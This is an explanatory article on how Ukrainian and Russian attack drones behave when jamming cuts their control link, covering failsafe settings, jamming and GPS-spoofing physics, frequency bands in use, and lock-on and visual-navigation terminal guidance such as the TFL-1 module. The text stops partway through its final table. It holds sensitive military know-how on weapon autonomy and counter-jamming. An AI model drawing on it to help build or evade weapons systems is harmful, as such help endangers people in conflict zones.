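# Autonomous terminal guidance in Ukrainian and Russian attack drones under electronic warfare

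## What does an attack drone do when it loses its link?

Autonomous terminal guidance is software that steers an attack drone from the start of its attack run to impact without help from the pilot. By 2024 both Ukraine and Russia were working on it for small, cheap drones, mainly because of electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to disrupt, deceive or locate an enemy's equipment. The pilots of most small attack drones in this war watch live video from the drone and send it steering commands by radio. An enemy can jam these signals with stronger radio noise, which leaves the drone flying without a pilot.

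An attack drone that loses its link follows its lost-link default, a setting chosen before take-off. These defaults vary widely between types of drone.

### Commands, video and satellite navigation

A piloted drone can depend on three radio signals. The pilot's controller sends commands many times a second to a receiver on the drone, which passes them to the flight controller, a small computer that sets the speed of each motor. The drone's camera feed is transmitted back to the pilot's screen or goggles. The drone also receives signals from GPS or a similar satellite system, which it uses to determine its position.

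When an attack drone loses its command signal, its motors and sensors still work, but nobody can steer it. If it loses only video, it still responds to the controls, but a pilot who flies by camera is steering blind. Video can also be lost without any enemy action. An attack drone usually flies very low at the end, where terrain and clutter get between it and the pilot's antenna. The picture often breaks up or cuts out just before impact, according to The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way Into Ukraine's FPV Drones*.

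Satellite navigation fails differently from the control link. *UAVs Path Deviation Attacks* (Betti Sorbelli, Conti and colleagues, 2020) explains that a receiver works out its position by timing signals from at least four satellites. Jamming stops the receiver from picking out those signals, while spoofing supplies counterfeit ones that make it calculate a false position. Civilian GPS signals carry no authentication, and in one experiment the survey covers, a fake signal that overpowered the real one was enough to hijack DJI and Parrot drones.

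Satellite navigation matters most when a drone has lost its control and video signals, because it usually can't return home on its own without it. A pilot with working video can fly the drone without satellite navigation.

### The drones in this war

Ukraine alone built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The early-2025 study by CSIS, a Washington think tank, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers. The drones relevant here fall into a few types.

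Camera quadcopters are four-rotor consumer drones, mainly the Mavic, made by the Chinese company DJI. Crews use them to watch the enemy and, after adding a release mechanism, to drop grenades or small bombs. The drones are meant to return and fly again.

First-person-view (FPV) drones descend from hobby racing quadcopters. The pilot wears goggles or watches a screen and flies the drone into the target, destroying both. In 2022 most had 7-inch propellers, but CSIS found that demand has since moved to 9- and 10-inch frames, which carry more and fly farther. The same frame can also serve as a bomber, a scout or a radio relay, depending on what the crew attaches.

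Small fixed-wing attack drones cannot hover, but they have a longer range than drones that can. Russia's Lancet is a factory-made loitering munition, a weapon that can circle while its operator looks for a target. The Molniya, also Russian, is much cruder and cheaper. It carries an explosive charge and a camera, and its pilot flies it much like an FPV drone.

The Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran-2, is far larger. It has a piston engine, a warhead of roughly 50 kg and a range of more than 1,000 km. The basic version has no remote pilot. The launch crew enters coordinates, and the drone flies to them using satellite navigation and inertial sensors, which estimate movement from acceleration and rotation. Russia has since fitted some with cameras and radio links.

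### What the manuals prescribe

The Mavic has the most elaborate default response. According to the Mavic 3 manual (DJI, 2024), if the user has selected "return to home" and the aircraft has recorded its take-off point, it brakes, hovers and starts back after more than six seconds without a controller signal. In good light it plans a route around obstacles. In poor light it first flies back 50 m along the route it came, then climbs to a preset height (100 m by default) and flies straight home. Losing the video signal also triggers a return. The user can choose a different response, and DJI (2023) lists return, descend and hover as the options for the closely related Mavic 3 Pro.

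Most of this depends on satellite navigation. With a weak satellite signal, the Mavic 3 may switch to a mode in which it can drift with the wind, hover for a while and then land wherever it is. Its downward cameras can hold it in place without satellites, but DJI says they work best at heights of 0.5 to 30 m, and a crew dropping grenades has good reason to fly higher to avoid rifle fire.

The racing-type FPV drone did none of this out of the box. It fell.

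The details are in Betaflight's *Failsafe*, the guide to a free flight-controller program that runs on a large share of hobby racing quadcopters and on many of the war drones that grew out of them. In version 4.5 the sequence runs as follows:

- After 100 milliseconds without valid commands, the controller registers a loss. It keeps applying the last stick positions until 300 milliseconds have passed.
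- It then centres the sticks and cuts the throttle to zero. If commands come back during this period, the pilot regains control at once.
- At 1.5 seconds it stops the motors. The pilot can restart them only after the signal has been good again for a set time and he has reset the arming switch.

At 100 km/h, a drone covers about 8 m under power in the first 300 milliseconds after losing its link, then begins to fall. By the time its motors stop for good, it has travelled roughly 40 m in all and lost perhaps 7 m of height, ignoring drag and any dive it was already in. A drone that loses its link while diving on a tank 15 m away will therefore probably still hit it, but one on a low approach 200 m out will fall short.

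These controllers can also hover or return if the owner sets them up for it. Betaflight's return mode, GPS Rescue, needs a satellite receiver, which is an extra part on a drone that isn't expected to come back. For hovering, the owner can choose a throttle value that roughly holds the drone up during the 1.5-second grace period, or for longer in a separate "landing mode", but nothing keeps it over one spot. Cleanflight, an older program of the same kind, lists drop and land as its procedures. GEPRC, which sells ready-built FPV drones, says in its guide *Emergency & FailSafe* that "drop" is the factory setting for most of its models without GPS.

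ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe*, part of the documentation for an open-source autopilot, warns that some cheap receivers respond to a lost signal by repeating the last commands they received. The flight controller then cannot detect that the link is lost, and the drone keeps following those commands. Some FPV drones may therefore have carried on after losing the link because of a cheap receiver, without anyone having chosen that behavior.

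When a multicopter running ArduPilot loses its link, it can return, land, brake, do nothing, or continue an automatic mission already under way, depending on the user's settings. If the user has chosen return and the satellite position is unusable, the aircraft lands instead. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so the default in ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* is to circle first, partly in the hope that the changing angle of the aircraft will bring the signal back, and to return to the launch point after a longer silence. If GPS is also lost for more than 20 seconds, the aeroplane estimates its position by dead reckoning, working forward from the last known position. *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, a guide to the rival PX4 autopilot, uses "hold" to mean hovering for a multicopter and circling for an aeroplane.

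There is no comparable public documentation for the purpose-built Russian weapons, so it is hard for outsiders to know what an early Lancet or Molniya did when it lost its operator's signal. A Molniya with hobby electronics could have had any of the settings above. The basic Shahed has no command link to lose and flies to its preset coordinates.

All of these are factory settings or published options, and a workshop behind the front can change them in minutes. A manual is therefore good evidence of a type's original settings but poor evidence of what a particular brigade flew. Still, the original settings clearly differed. The Mavic and hobby aircraft with a full autopilot were set to hover or return home when they lost their link, whereas an ordinary FPV drone usually fell, so adding lock-on to an FPV drone usually replaces a fall rather than a hover or a return home.

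### A decision made in advance

Whoever chooses a drone's lost-link default must do so in advance, without knowing where the drone will be when the link drops or who will be underneath it. They also have to guess what the drone will be doing, because a good setting for one task can be terrible for another. INAV, another open-source flight-control program, has an option called "none", which makes the aircraft take no action when it loses its link. Its documentation recommends this option for pre-programmed routes that run beyond radio range but calls it "highly unsafe" for manual flight.

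Returning home mainly protects the aircraft, which is useful for a camera drone but pointless for a one-way weapon. It can also restore the link, since the drone flies back towards the pilot's antenna. Betaflight's *GPS Rescue* describes the aim as bringing the craft home until it is close enough for the pilot to regain control.

Civil regulators care most about a separate aim, protecting people on the ground. An amending text for the European Union's drone rules from EASA, the bloc's aviation safety agency, calls for a dependable way either to recover a lost command link or to end the flight with less effect on third parties. Letting the drone fall can be the safer way to end it. Betaflight recommends against its gentler-looking landing mode because the drone drifts uncontrolled with the breeze and can come down on people with its propellers still under power. Cutting the motors keeps the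 crash near where the link failed.

Hovering and circling protect something less tangible, the operator's chance to decide again. DJI Wanda, an administrator on the company's forum, quoted a DJI manual under which the aircraft hovers for 10 seconds and, if the signal comes back, waits for the pilot's commands. Other systems also leave the next move to the human. A multicopter under ArduPilot stays in its return or landing mode after the link recovers until the pilot works the mode switch. Betaflight ends a rescue flight only when the signal has recovered and the pilot has pushed the sticks well away from centre, which lets him wait until he has a picture and knows where he is. (ArduPilot's aeroplanes are an exception: if the signal returns during the first, short stage, they go back to their previous mode unprompted.)

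None of these documents covers armed drones. An FPV drone that falls with a live charge endangers anyone beneath it, so the civil argument for dropping applies only in part. But a drone that hovers, returns or falls still breaks off its attack. The strike then doesn't continue without a human who can see whether the supposed tank is a tractor or has driven in among houses.

Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commanders and operators intended must either end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Losing the link doesn't by itself require a weapon to stop, but if it can't finish within those limits, it must end the engagement because it can't get operator input. The directive doesn't bind Ukraine or Russia.

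### Lock-on and machine target selection

Drones that continue their attack after losing the link do so in different ways, which early reports often failed to distinguish. Serhii Sternenko, a Ukrainian activist who raises money for drones, posted a video of an FPV drone hitting a Russian tank at the edge of a tree line and claimed it had flown the final stage on its own under heavy jamming. The War Zone thought the claim was a bit overblown. The footage was consistent with an autopilot that held the drone on its last course, which can be enough to hit a parked vehicle. It was also consistent with lock-on, which would be a bigger step because a drone that only holds its course will miss if the target drives away.

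With lock-on, a human marks an object in the camera image, and onboard software tracks it and steers the drone to it. If the pilot marks a tank and a jammer then cuts the link, the drone keeps flying towards that tank, even if the tank is moving. The American Switchblade, a small loitering munition that Ukraine has also used, has a comparable autopilot that takes over for the final run and helps it hit moving targets.

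Machine target selection means that software, rather than a person, picks the particular object to strike, usually from categories it was trained to recognize. For example, a crew might send a drone towards a tree line without marking a target, and software trained on pictures of tanks would steer it into the first match. The crew would have chosen the place and the category of target, but not the particular tank, which possibly nobody had seen.

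The difference between lock-on and autonomous target selection matters most when the link fails. With lock-on, the software carries out a choice that a human made while he still had a picture, though that choice may be out of date. With autonomous selection, the software chooses the target after the human has lost contact. The U.S. Department of Defense made a similar distinction in the 2012 version of its directive. It required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets that nobody had selected beforehand. This allowed a drone to finish a strike on a marked target but not to hunt for a new one. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) gives the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by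 an operator.

Semi-autonomous and fully autonomous attacks can be hard to tell apart from the outside, since both end with a drone flying itself into a vehicle. Examining the hardware may not help either. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that militaries field some weapons as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, although the weapons could run fully autonomously. CSIS found in early 2025 that systems with autonomous functions in Ukraine typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves, and that a human still decided whether to engage.

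## How did jamming make link loss routine?

An attack drone is usually farthest from its pilot when it reaches the target. It is also closest to any jammer the target has, and near the ground, where trees, hills and buildings block the pilot's signal. A drone can therefore fly 10 km without trouble and then lose its link in the last few seconds, within sight of a tank.

### Why a small jammer can drown out a distant pilot

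A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a pilot is 10 km from his drone, a jammer is 200 m from it, and both transmit with equal power through similar antennas. The jammer is 50 times closer, so its noise reaches the drone 50² = 2,500 times stronger than the pilot's commands. At these distances, a jammer transmitting 0.4 milliwatts would deliver as much power to the drone as a pilot transmitting 1 watt.

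Real jammers are much less effective than this, mainly because they have to spread their power. The defender often doesn't know which frequency the next drone will use, so he transmits noise across a wide band, and only the noise on the drone's own channel interferes with the link. If a jammer covers 900 MHz evenly and the control link occupies 1 MHz of it, the jammer's advantage falls from 2,500 to less than 3. The pilot can also point a directional antenna at his drone, and some control links work even when the signal is weaker than the noise around it.

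Estimates of the range of front-line jammers vary widely. An article in The Economist, *Fighting the war in Ukraine on the electromagnetic spectrum* (2025), gives about 50 m for most tactical jammers. The Kyiv Independent reports that trench jammers work at up to 10 km, which is probably the maximum for the best equipment in good conditions.

An FPV drone that loses its link only 50 m from its target can still miss. If it is flying at 100 km/h, 3 m above the ground, on the usual Betaflight settings, it keeps its power for 0.3 seconds after losing the link and then drops. It hits the ground about 0.8 seconds later, roughly 20 m short of the target. A drone in a steep dive has a better chance because it is already falling roughly where the pilot aimed it.

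A jammer beside the target mainly blocks the pilot's commands, because the drone receiving them is close to the jammer. The video receiver is with the pilot, about as far from the jammer as from the drone's video transmitter, so the jammer has no distance advantage there. The pilot may therefore still see the target clearly after the drone has stopped responding. To block the video as well, the enemy needs a much stronger jammer or one closer to the pilot, with a reasonably clear path to the pilot's antenna.

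### The radio horizon

Drones also lose their links when nobody is jamming them. At the frequencies they use, radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the pilot's antenna and the drone's need a fairly clear path between them. On perfectly smooth ground, the curve of the Earth limits that path to roughly:

range in km ≈ 3.57 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in meters. If the pilot's antenna stands on a 4 m mast, the limit shrinks quickly as the drone comes down:

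| Height of the drone | Line of sight to the pilot's antenna |
|---|---|
| 100 m | about 43 km |
| 30 m | about 27 km |
| 10 m | about 18 km |
| 1 m | about 11 km |

The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly towards the ground, which adds about 15 percent to these distances. But the formula ignores obstacles on the ground, which usually matter more than the curve of the Earth when the pilot is 10 km away. At that distance, the pilot's signal reaches the target area almost horizontally. If a row of 15 m trees stands 100 m in front of the target, the drone loses its direct path to the pilot once it descends below about 15 m. Some signal still bends around the trees, but it is much weaker and so easier to jam.

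In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer, describes link loss from the pilot's side. He served for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas, with operators often up to 10 km from the target. Some targets were out of reach simply because they were behind a hill or a tall building. Sometimes the pilot could climb, point the drone at the target and hope that inertia would carry it there after he lost control, but this was a poor way to hit a doorway or basement entrance.

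### How jamming spread

Russia had the world's largest electronic warfare force when it invaded in 2022, with various powerful but bulky systems. These could break a drone's control link. FlightGlobal, reporting on an early study by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, wrote that Russian ground systems could also force drones to land and help direct artillery at the stations controlling them. As the front line settled, Russia could put large numbers of its systems where they had the most effect.

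By late 2023 jamming affected the whole war. In November Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, published an essay that listed Russia's greater number of electronic warfare systems among the main threats. In Oman Observer's *The invisible war in Ukraine being fought over radio waves*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, compared the effect of electronic warfare on the fighting to that of weather and terrain. In December, New America's *The Future of War is Electromagnetic* (2023) described Ukrainian operators watching helplessly as their drones lost signal and dropped.

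FPV drones could now also reach Russia's large jamming systems, so the crews had to pull back 10 to 15 km from the front. This made the jammers much less effective, because a jammer 10 km from a drone needs 100 times as much power as one 1 km away to put the same noise into the drone's receiver.

So both armies also put small jammers close to whatever needed protecting. The basic device is a cheap metal box with aerials. Yaroslav Filimonov, who runs the Ukrainian manufacturer Kvertus, said monthly production rose from 100 devices at the start of 2022 to 1,000 by 2023 and 5,000 by early 2025. RUSI's *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* says electronic warfare in Ukraine has become a company-level asset, meaning that a unit of perhaps a hundred soldiers has its own. It attributes this to smaller electronics and batteries, and to radios that software can switch between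 tasks.

According to the Odessa Journal, Ukraine's short-range crews use trench sets, anti-drone rifles and systems mounted on pickup trucks. They watch the spectrum for an approaching drone, work out its frequency and switch on the right jammer. Other vehicles carry their own jammers. *Electromagnetic Operations in Ukraine*, an article in the RUSI Journal, opens with a photograph of a farm tractor near Orikhiv with an anti-FPV jammer on its roof. Mounting the jammer on the target is the worst arrangement for an attacking pilot, because the drone has to fly straight at it.

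Drone makers responded by moving to frequencies that the jammers didn't cover. In 2023 most control links used two bands, around 868 and 915 MHz. By 2025 they had spread out between about 300 and 1,200 MHz, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews with Ukrainian and Australian practitioners and specialists.

A change of frequency could be devastating until the other side adapted its jammers. In July 2024, Russian drones in the southern Donbas switched from the usual 700–1,000 MHz to 400–500 MHz, where the Ukrainian jammers were useless. They flew deep behind the lines, cut off units and destroyed tens of vehicles a day. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, called it a "Russian safari". Ukraine took weeks to obtain jammers that worked at 500 MHz and steady the situation.

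Beskrestnov later estimated that on one part of the front, about 20 percent of Russian drones used 400–490 MHz, 30 percent used 720–1,020 MHz and the rest used 2.1–2.3 GHz (Ukrainska Pravda, *A shield against FPV drones*, 2025). A jammer built for the two standard bands of 2023 would have missed at least 70 percent of them. The mix varies by location, so a vehicle moving along the front can't rely on one setting. Many vehicles now carry half a dozen antennas, each of which uses a lot of power. In early 2025, a Ukrainian officer in the defense ministry's technology unit estimated that either jamming or drone practice changed in a major way every 8 to 12 weeks.

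Jamming also hurts the side that does it. When Jajcay's own army switched on its jammers, his team sometimes couldn't take off for hours. Infantrymen with portable jammers turned them on whenever they heard a drone, without checking whose it was. A jammer is also a strong radio source that the enemy can locate and attack. In spring 2026 Ukraine was successfully striking Russian electronic warfare and radar sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

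Even so, jamming continues. In a November 2025 Reuters report, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, Pavlov and Hunder called jammers ubiquitous on the front lines. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* reported in 2026 that Russia was actively jamming satellite navigation, control channels and data links. But Molloy found that there were too few jammers, covering too few frequencies, to protect the whole front, so a pilot's chances depend heavily on where he flies and which band he uses.

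### How many drones jamming brought down

Jajcay kept a count of his team's sorties, and it is unusually clear about what it includes:

- 43 percent hit the intended target and exploded.
- 31 percent went down to enemy jamming.
- About 10 percent hit the target, but the charge didn't go off.
- About 3 percent failed because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning.
- At least 3 percent failed because of interference from another drone, friendly or hostile.

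If these categories don't overlap, about 10 percent is left for flat batteries, collisions with trees and everything else. Enemy jamming caused a little over half of all failures. Excluding the sorties that failed because of enemy jamming, the team's hit rate would have been about 62 percent, which is a rough estimate of what it could have achieved with complete protection from that jamming.

The count leaves out missions that the team turned down. With those included, the success rate falls to between 20 and 30 percent, which implies that the team declined between 30 percent and just over half of the requests it received. It declined them because of weather, technical faults or interference, and Jajcay doesn't say how much each contributed. The 31 percent includes only drones that took off, so it leaves out some of the harm that jamming did. On the other hand, commanders sometimes insisted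 on flying into areas where enemy jammers were almost certainly on, which increased the losses.

These figures come from one team in one sector with heavy fighting, and he doesn't give the number of sorties. A mortar or a bomber drone had already hit most of the team's targets, so these weren't typical hunts for moving tanks. I would treat the figures as a good account of what an ordinary radio-controlled FPV team experienced in 2024 and early 2025, but not as an average for the war.

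Other published figures are older or measure something else. EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks* reports a Russian counter-drone unit's claim that 90 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones around Bakhmut failed to reach their targets. The unit was describing its own success, and the article says distance and terrain also contributed. RUSI's early estimate that a Ukrainian drone lasted roughly seven days, reported by FlightGlobal, covers drones in general, many of them reusable, and does not include a hit rate.

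Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* gives a more recent RUSI figure for long-range drones attacking well-defended sites in Russia. Those drones also have to get past missiles and guns, so the other 90 percent can't be attributed to jamming alone.

At Jajcay's figure of about $500 per sortie, enemy jamming cost his team around $360 in wasted drones for every successful hit, which is not much by military standards. But the crew also lost the strike. If a drone fell 20 m short, the target vehicle could drive away before the next one arrived.

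### Why returning and hovering failed too

Returning home is a sensible response to a short-range jammer, because a Mavic that backs off by 100 m may already be out of the jammer's range, and its pilot can take over again. But the drone normally needs satellite navigation to find its way home, and satellite signals are far easier to jam than a control link. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so a jammer 10 km from the drone is 2,000 times closer and, at equal power, its signal is 4 million times stronger when it reaches the drone. One transmitter can therefore jam satellite navigation over a much wider area than it can jam the control link, and a drone that has escaped the jammer beside the target may still be unable to determine its position.

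Ordinary FPV drones didn't have this option. The ones Jajcay flew had no GPS receiver, compass or inertial navigation system, to save money. The pilot found his way by knowing the terrain and listening to a navigator, and both methods depended on the link. A GPS receiver often wouldn't have helped, because GPS jamming was so widespread.

Fixed-wing drones with an autopilot can keep flying without satellite signals, but they gradually lose track of where they are. Gallo and Barrientos (2022) explain in *GNSS-Denied Semi Direct Visual Navigation for Autonomous UAVs Aided by PI-Inspired Inertial* that a small aircraft can keep itself level with its own sensors and estimate its speed over the ground, partly from the wind it measured before the satellite signal failed. It works out its position by adding up that speed over time, so any errors in the speed build up in the position estimate.

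If the wind has changed by 2 m per second since the signal failed, the aircraft's position estimate can be off by 120 m after one minute and by 1.2 km after ten. Gallo and Barrientos conclude that without satellites an aircraft of this kind can't reliably return to a safe recovery point, and that it is lost when its fuel or battery runs out. They propose using a camera to slow the drift, but they tested this in simulation.

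A faked satellite signal can be worse than none, because the autopilot keeps navigating by it. Suppose a drone is returning to its take-off point and a spoofer shifts its calculated position 5 km to the west. The drone flies until the calculated position matches the take-off point, which puts it 5 km too far east. A Ukrainian drone on the eastern front could easily land among Russian troops this way.

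Hovering only helps if the link comes back soon. It may when another drone has briefly strayed onto the same channel, but a jammer can stay on for hours, far longer than a small quadcopter's battery lasts, and a drone hovering within its range stays cut off. Jajcay says that FPV drones can't really hover, since their designers built them to race.

A hovering drone is also easier to shoot than a moving one. One of Molloy's interviewees said it was nearly impossible to hit a small drone with an assault rifle when it was 300 m away and moving at 60 km/h. Another described footage from Kursk, where Russian drones had to slow down among the trees and Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. If nobody shoots the hovering drone and it lands when its battery runs low, the enemy may pick it up and get the technology on board.

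When a reusable camera drone loses its link, trying to fly it home may be worthwhile even if the chance of success is modest. An FPV crew, however, lost both the drone and the strike whether the drone fell, hovered until its battery died or landed in a field. If it flew on towards the target instead, the crew lost no extra equipment and might still get a hit, but they had to accept that nobody could call off the attack.

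## How does a drone finish a strike after the link is gone?

With lock-on, a drone can finish its attack after a jammer has cut the pilot off, as long as he marked the target first.

### From the pilot's mark to impact

The pilot first flies to the area by video, as on any other FPV mission. When he sees the target, he puts a marker on it and confirms. According to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, he can pick anything on the screen, such as a soldier, a bunker or an air defense launcher, but only while the video link works.

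From then on, many times a second, the software finds the object in the newest frame, measures how far it has moved from where it should be in the picture, and changes the drone's course to bring it back. If the tank slides to the right, the drone turns right. The camera, computer and motors are all on board, so this continues when the link drops. The Kyiv Independent compares the tracking to the autofocus of a decent camera, which has followed moving subjects for years. An analyst quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* says Russian drones with this technology work in much the same way, with the operator determining the target and the drone pursuing it.

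A Russian intercept of a Ukrainian drone's video shows the pilot handing over control. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes several signal losses early in the recording. At 56 seconds, a menu appears with a message that the system is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later, the drone has locked on, the text has changed from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies at the chosen point without further input. The recording is good evidence of how a pilot hands over control, but weaker evidence that this drone flew the last stretch without a link, because the signal losses described in the article all came before the lock.

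The pilot can still intervene after handing control to the drone, as long as the link works. On one newer Ukrainian model, he can move the aim point or correct the attack until he loses contact, according to Channel 24's *Украинский FPV-дрон с ИИ научился проводить атаки даже после потери связи*. CSIS also found that, in Ukrainian practice, operators can override autonomous functions.

If the link fails before the pilot has marked a target, the software has nothing to follow, and the drone defaults to its preset lost-link behavior. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) cites the head of a Ukrainian drone maker, who complained in summer 2024 that Russian jammers stood along the front line rather than near the targets, which made it hard to keep a connection after launch. Lock-on doesn't help a drone that loses its link 8 km short of the target.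 The newer model in Channel 24's report partly addresses this with a cruise mode that holds course, height and speed through a patch of interference without constant commands, but the pilot still needs the link back afterward.

Lock-on is also useful when nobody is jamming, because a satellite-linked drone's own attack maneuvers can cut it off from its pilot. The Hornet, a mid-range attack drone made by Perennial Autonomy, communicates through an onboard Starlink terminal. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, says steep dives and hard maneuvers sometimes turn the antenna away from the satellite and break the connection (UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* relays his account from Business Insider).

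The software is less precise than a good pilot, who can aim for the thinner armor on the back of a tank. According to the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, the system in the intercepted video could not target particular weak points. CSIS found that Ukrainian forces expected these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact spot. A locked-on drone may therefore hit a tank but do less damage than a hand-flown one.

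### Reaching the area without satellites

Lock-on guides a drone only at the end of its flight. A drone that travels 100 km first has to find the right area, often while its satellite navigation is jammed or spoofed. Both sides use visual navigation to do this.

Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio specialist, describes the method in UA.News' *Russia has equipped the Geran-4 and Geran-5 with electronic warfare-resistant navigation systems*. The crew loads images of the terrain along the route into the drone's memory. During the flight, software compares them with the view from the drone's camera to locate the drone and correct its course. Ordinary Google satellite images are good enough for basic navigation. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, Ukraine's defense ministry describes a similar system on Ukrainian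 longer-range drones, which matches roads, rivers and the shape of the land against stored satellite imagery.

The main benefit is that each good match corrects the drone's position estimate, so drift starts again from a small error instead of continuing to build up. In principle, a reusable drone could also use these matches to find its way home after losing both its link and its satellite signal.

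Matching a camera's view to a stored picture of the ground is a decades-old technique. American Tomahawk cruise missiles used a version called DSMAC, and Russia's Kh-101 missile has a similar one. UNN's *How the Russians made their "Gerans" even more dangerous* explains that accuracy depends on lighting, the season and the length of shadows, and is noticeably worse at night without extra lighting or special image processing. UNN calls the system a less accurate backup to satellite navigation. A jammer can't interfere with it directly, but the ground may no longer look like the stored picture, for example if snow has covered a green field.

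Beskrestnov says Russia has long used visual navigation on the Molniya, the Lancet and the V2U, another Russian attack drone. Investigators have more recently found it on the Geran-4 and Geran-5, jet-powered relatives of the Shahed. Novyny.LIVE's *Российские Шахеды научились обходить действия РЭБ* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence described an optical system called "Susanin" on improved Geran-4s. Channel 24's *"Герань-5" навчилася літати без GPS* notes that nobody has officially confirmed that a new version of the Geran-5, the "K5", exists or that it uses DSMAC-type navigation.

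A Geran flying to the coordinates of a power station may need only visual navigation to finish the strike. A truck isn't in the stored pictures, so a drone sent to hit one still needs a person to mark it or software to select it.

### Following pixels or recognizing a tank

The simplest lock-on software follows a patch of pixels. When the pilot marks a truck, the software stores the small piece of the image under the marker and searches each new frame for the closest match. It has no information about what a truck is, so it would track a bush in the same way.

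This can work well in open ground and steady light. But if the truck drives into the shadow of a tree line, its pixels darken and the edge of the shadow cuts across its outline. The stored patch then matches the truck badly and may match a piece of road better. Branches cause similar trouble by covering parts of the truck with leaves.

The target's image also changes as the drone approaches. An object looks ten times as long from 45 m as it did from 450 m, so the software has to keep updating its stored patch. Each update can include a little of the background, and after enough updates the drone may be following the ground beside the truck.

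Object-recognition software instead uses a neural network trained on many pictures of objects such as tanks and trucks. In each frame from the drone's camera, the network picks out regions that resemble its training examples and gives each a label and a confidence score. If the training pictures include tanks in shadow and tanks half hidden by trees, the network can keep finding the marked tank even when almost every pixel has changed. It can also find a tank again when one comes out from behind a tree. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that this was among the biggest changes in his software.

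The weakness is that the network detects tanks in general, rather than the particular tank the pilot marked. If two tanks pass each other behind trees, the software has to work out which one the pilot marked, perhaps from where each reappears. If it gets this wrong, the drone attacks the other tank.

A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described such a system to Pavlov and Hunder. He said it had "its own memory bank", trained on motorcycles, cars and so on, and that if he set a point 2 or 3 km away from a car during the approach, the system would adjust to it. He may have meant that he marked the car itself from that distance, or that he marked a rough spot and the software moved the mark to a car. In the second case, the software would have some part in choosing the target.

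Recognition also needs more computing power, and a small drone can't carry much. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small sets of images, so the models run on cheap chips and developers can retrain them quickly. Many companies start from free software. The Kyiv Independent names YOLOv8, a widely used program for finding objects in pictures, and suggests it is economical but unlikely to be the best available.

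### The TFL-1 module

The Fourth Law sells the TFL-1, a small add-on computer for FPV drones. The company says the computer flies the drone for the last 500 m of the attack (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding*, 2025). Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, citing Le Monde, gives 400 to 500 m. Both figures are near the middle of the range for such systems in Ukraine, which is 100 to 1,000 m according to CSIS figures in Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*.

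Velhan lists three modes:

- Green is manual tracking.
- Red is AI targeting.
- Blue is an enhanced neural-network mode for armored targets.

The label "AI targeting" doesn't make clear whether the operator or the software picks the target, but Channel 24 describes an operator locking onto the target before the module takes over, so red is probably a form of lock-on. Blue seems to be the clearest case of object recognition, and it makes sense that the developers would start with armor, since a tank is large and has a distinctive shape. An engineer in a Ukrainian brigade that uses the module told Le Monde that many developers were working on AI guidance but that reliable performance was "extremely difficult", especially in recognizing soldiers on foot without advanced optics.

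The module costs about $70 according to the Kyiv Independent and $50 to $100 according to Velhan. The company says its first products add 10 to 20 percent to the cost of a drone, which matches a $50 to $100 module on a $500 drone. Velhan's figure of under 10 percent would be right only for a more expensive drone. At any of these prices, the module is cheap enough for a single-use weapon. It works only with Ukrainian systems, so Russian troops who capture one can't simply fit it to their own drones.

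Soldiers who tried the module said it could track a moving target from 400 m. Published figures on how often such drones hit in combat differ widely. In 2026 The Fourth Law and the drone maker TAF Industries presented the Kolibri 10 Advance, a 10-inch FPV drone with a built-in TFL-1. The makers claim it can lock on from up to 1 km, recognize objects as small as one square meter and follow targets moving at up to 80 km/h. Channel 24 notes that the makers gave no details of how they tested the drone to support their claims about its effectiveness.

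### Eighteen seconds without an abort

Suppose a pilot locks on from 450 m, the middle of the range Velhan gives, and the link fails at that moment. At 25 m per second (90 km/h, an assumed but realistic speed), the drone reaches the target in 18 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 m per second covers 25 m in that time, so someone across the street from the marked vehicle when the pilot lost control can be standing next to it when the drone hits.

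During those 18 seconds the pilot can't abort, even if he learns that the vehicle is an ambulance or that his own side has just captured it. If he has lost the command signal but still receives video, as can happen when a jammer is beside the target, he may see the mistake on his screen.

The time without control depends on where the link fails:

| Distance to the target when the link fails | Time to impact at 25 m/s | Distance a person walks |
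|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 2 s | 3 m |
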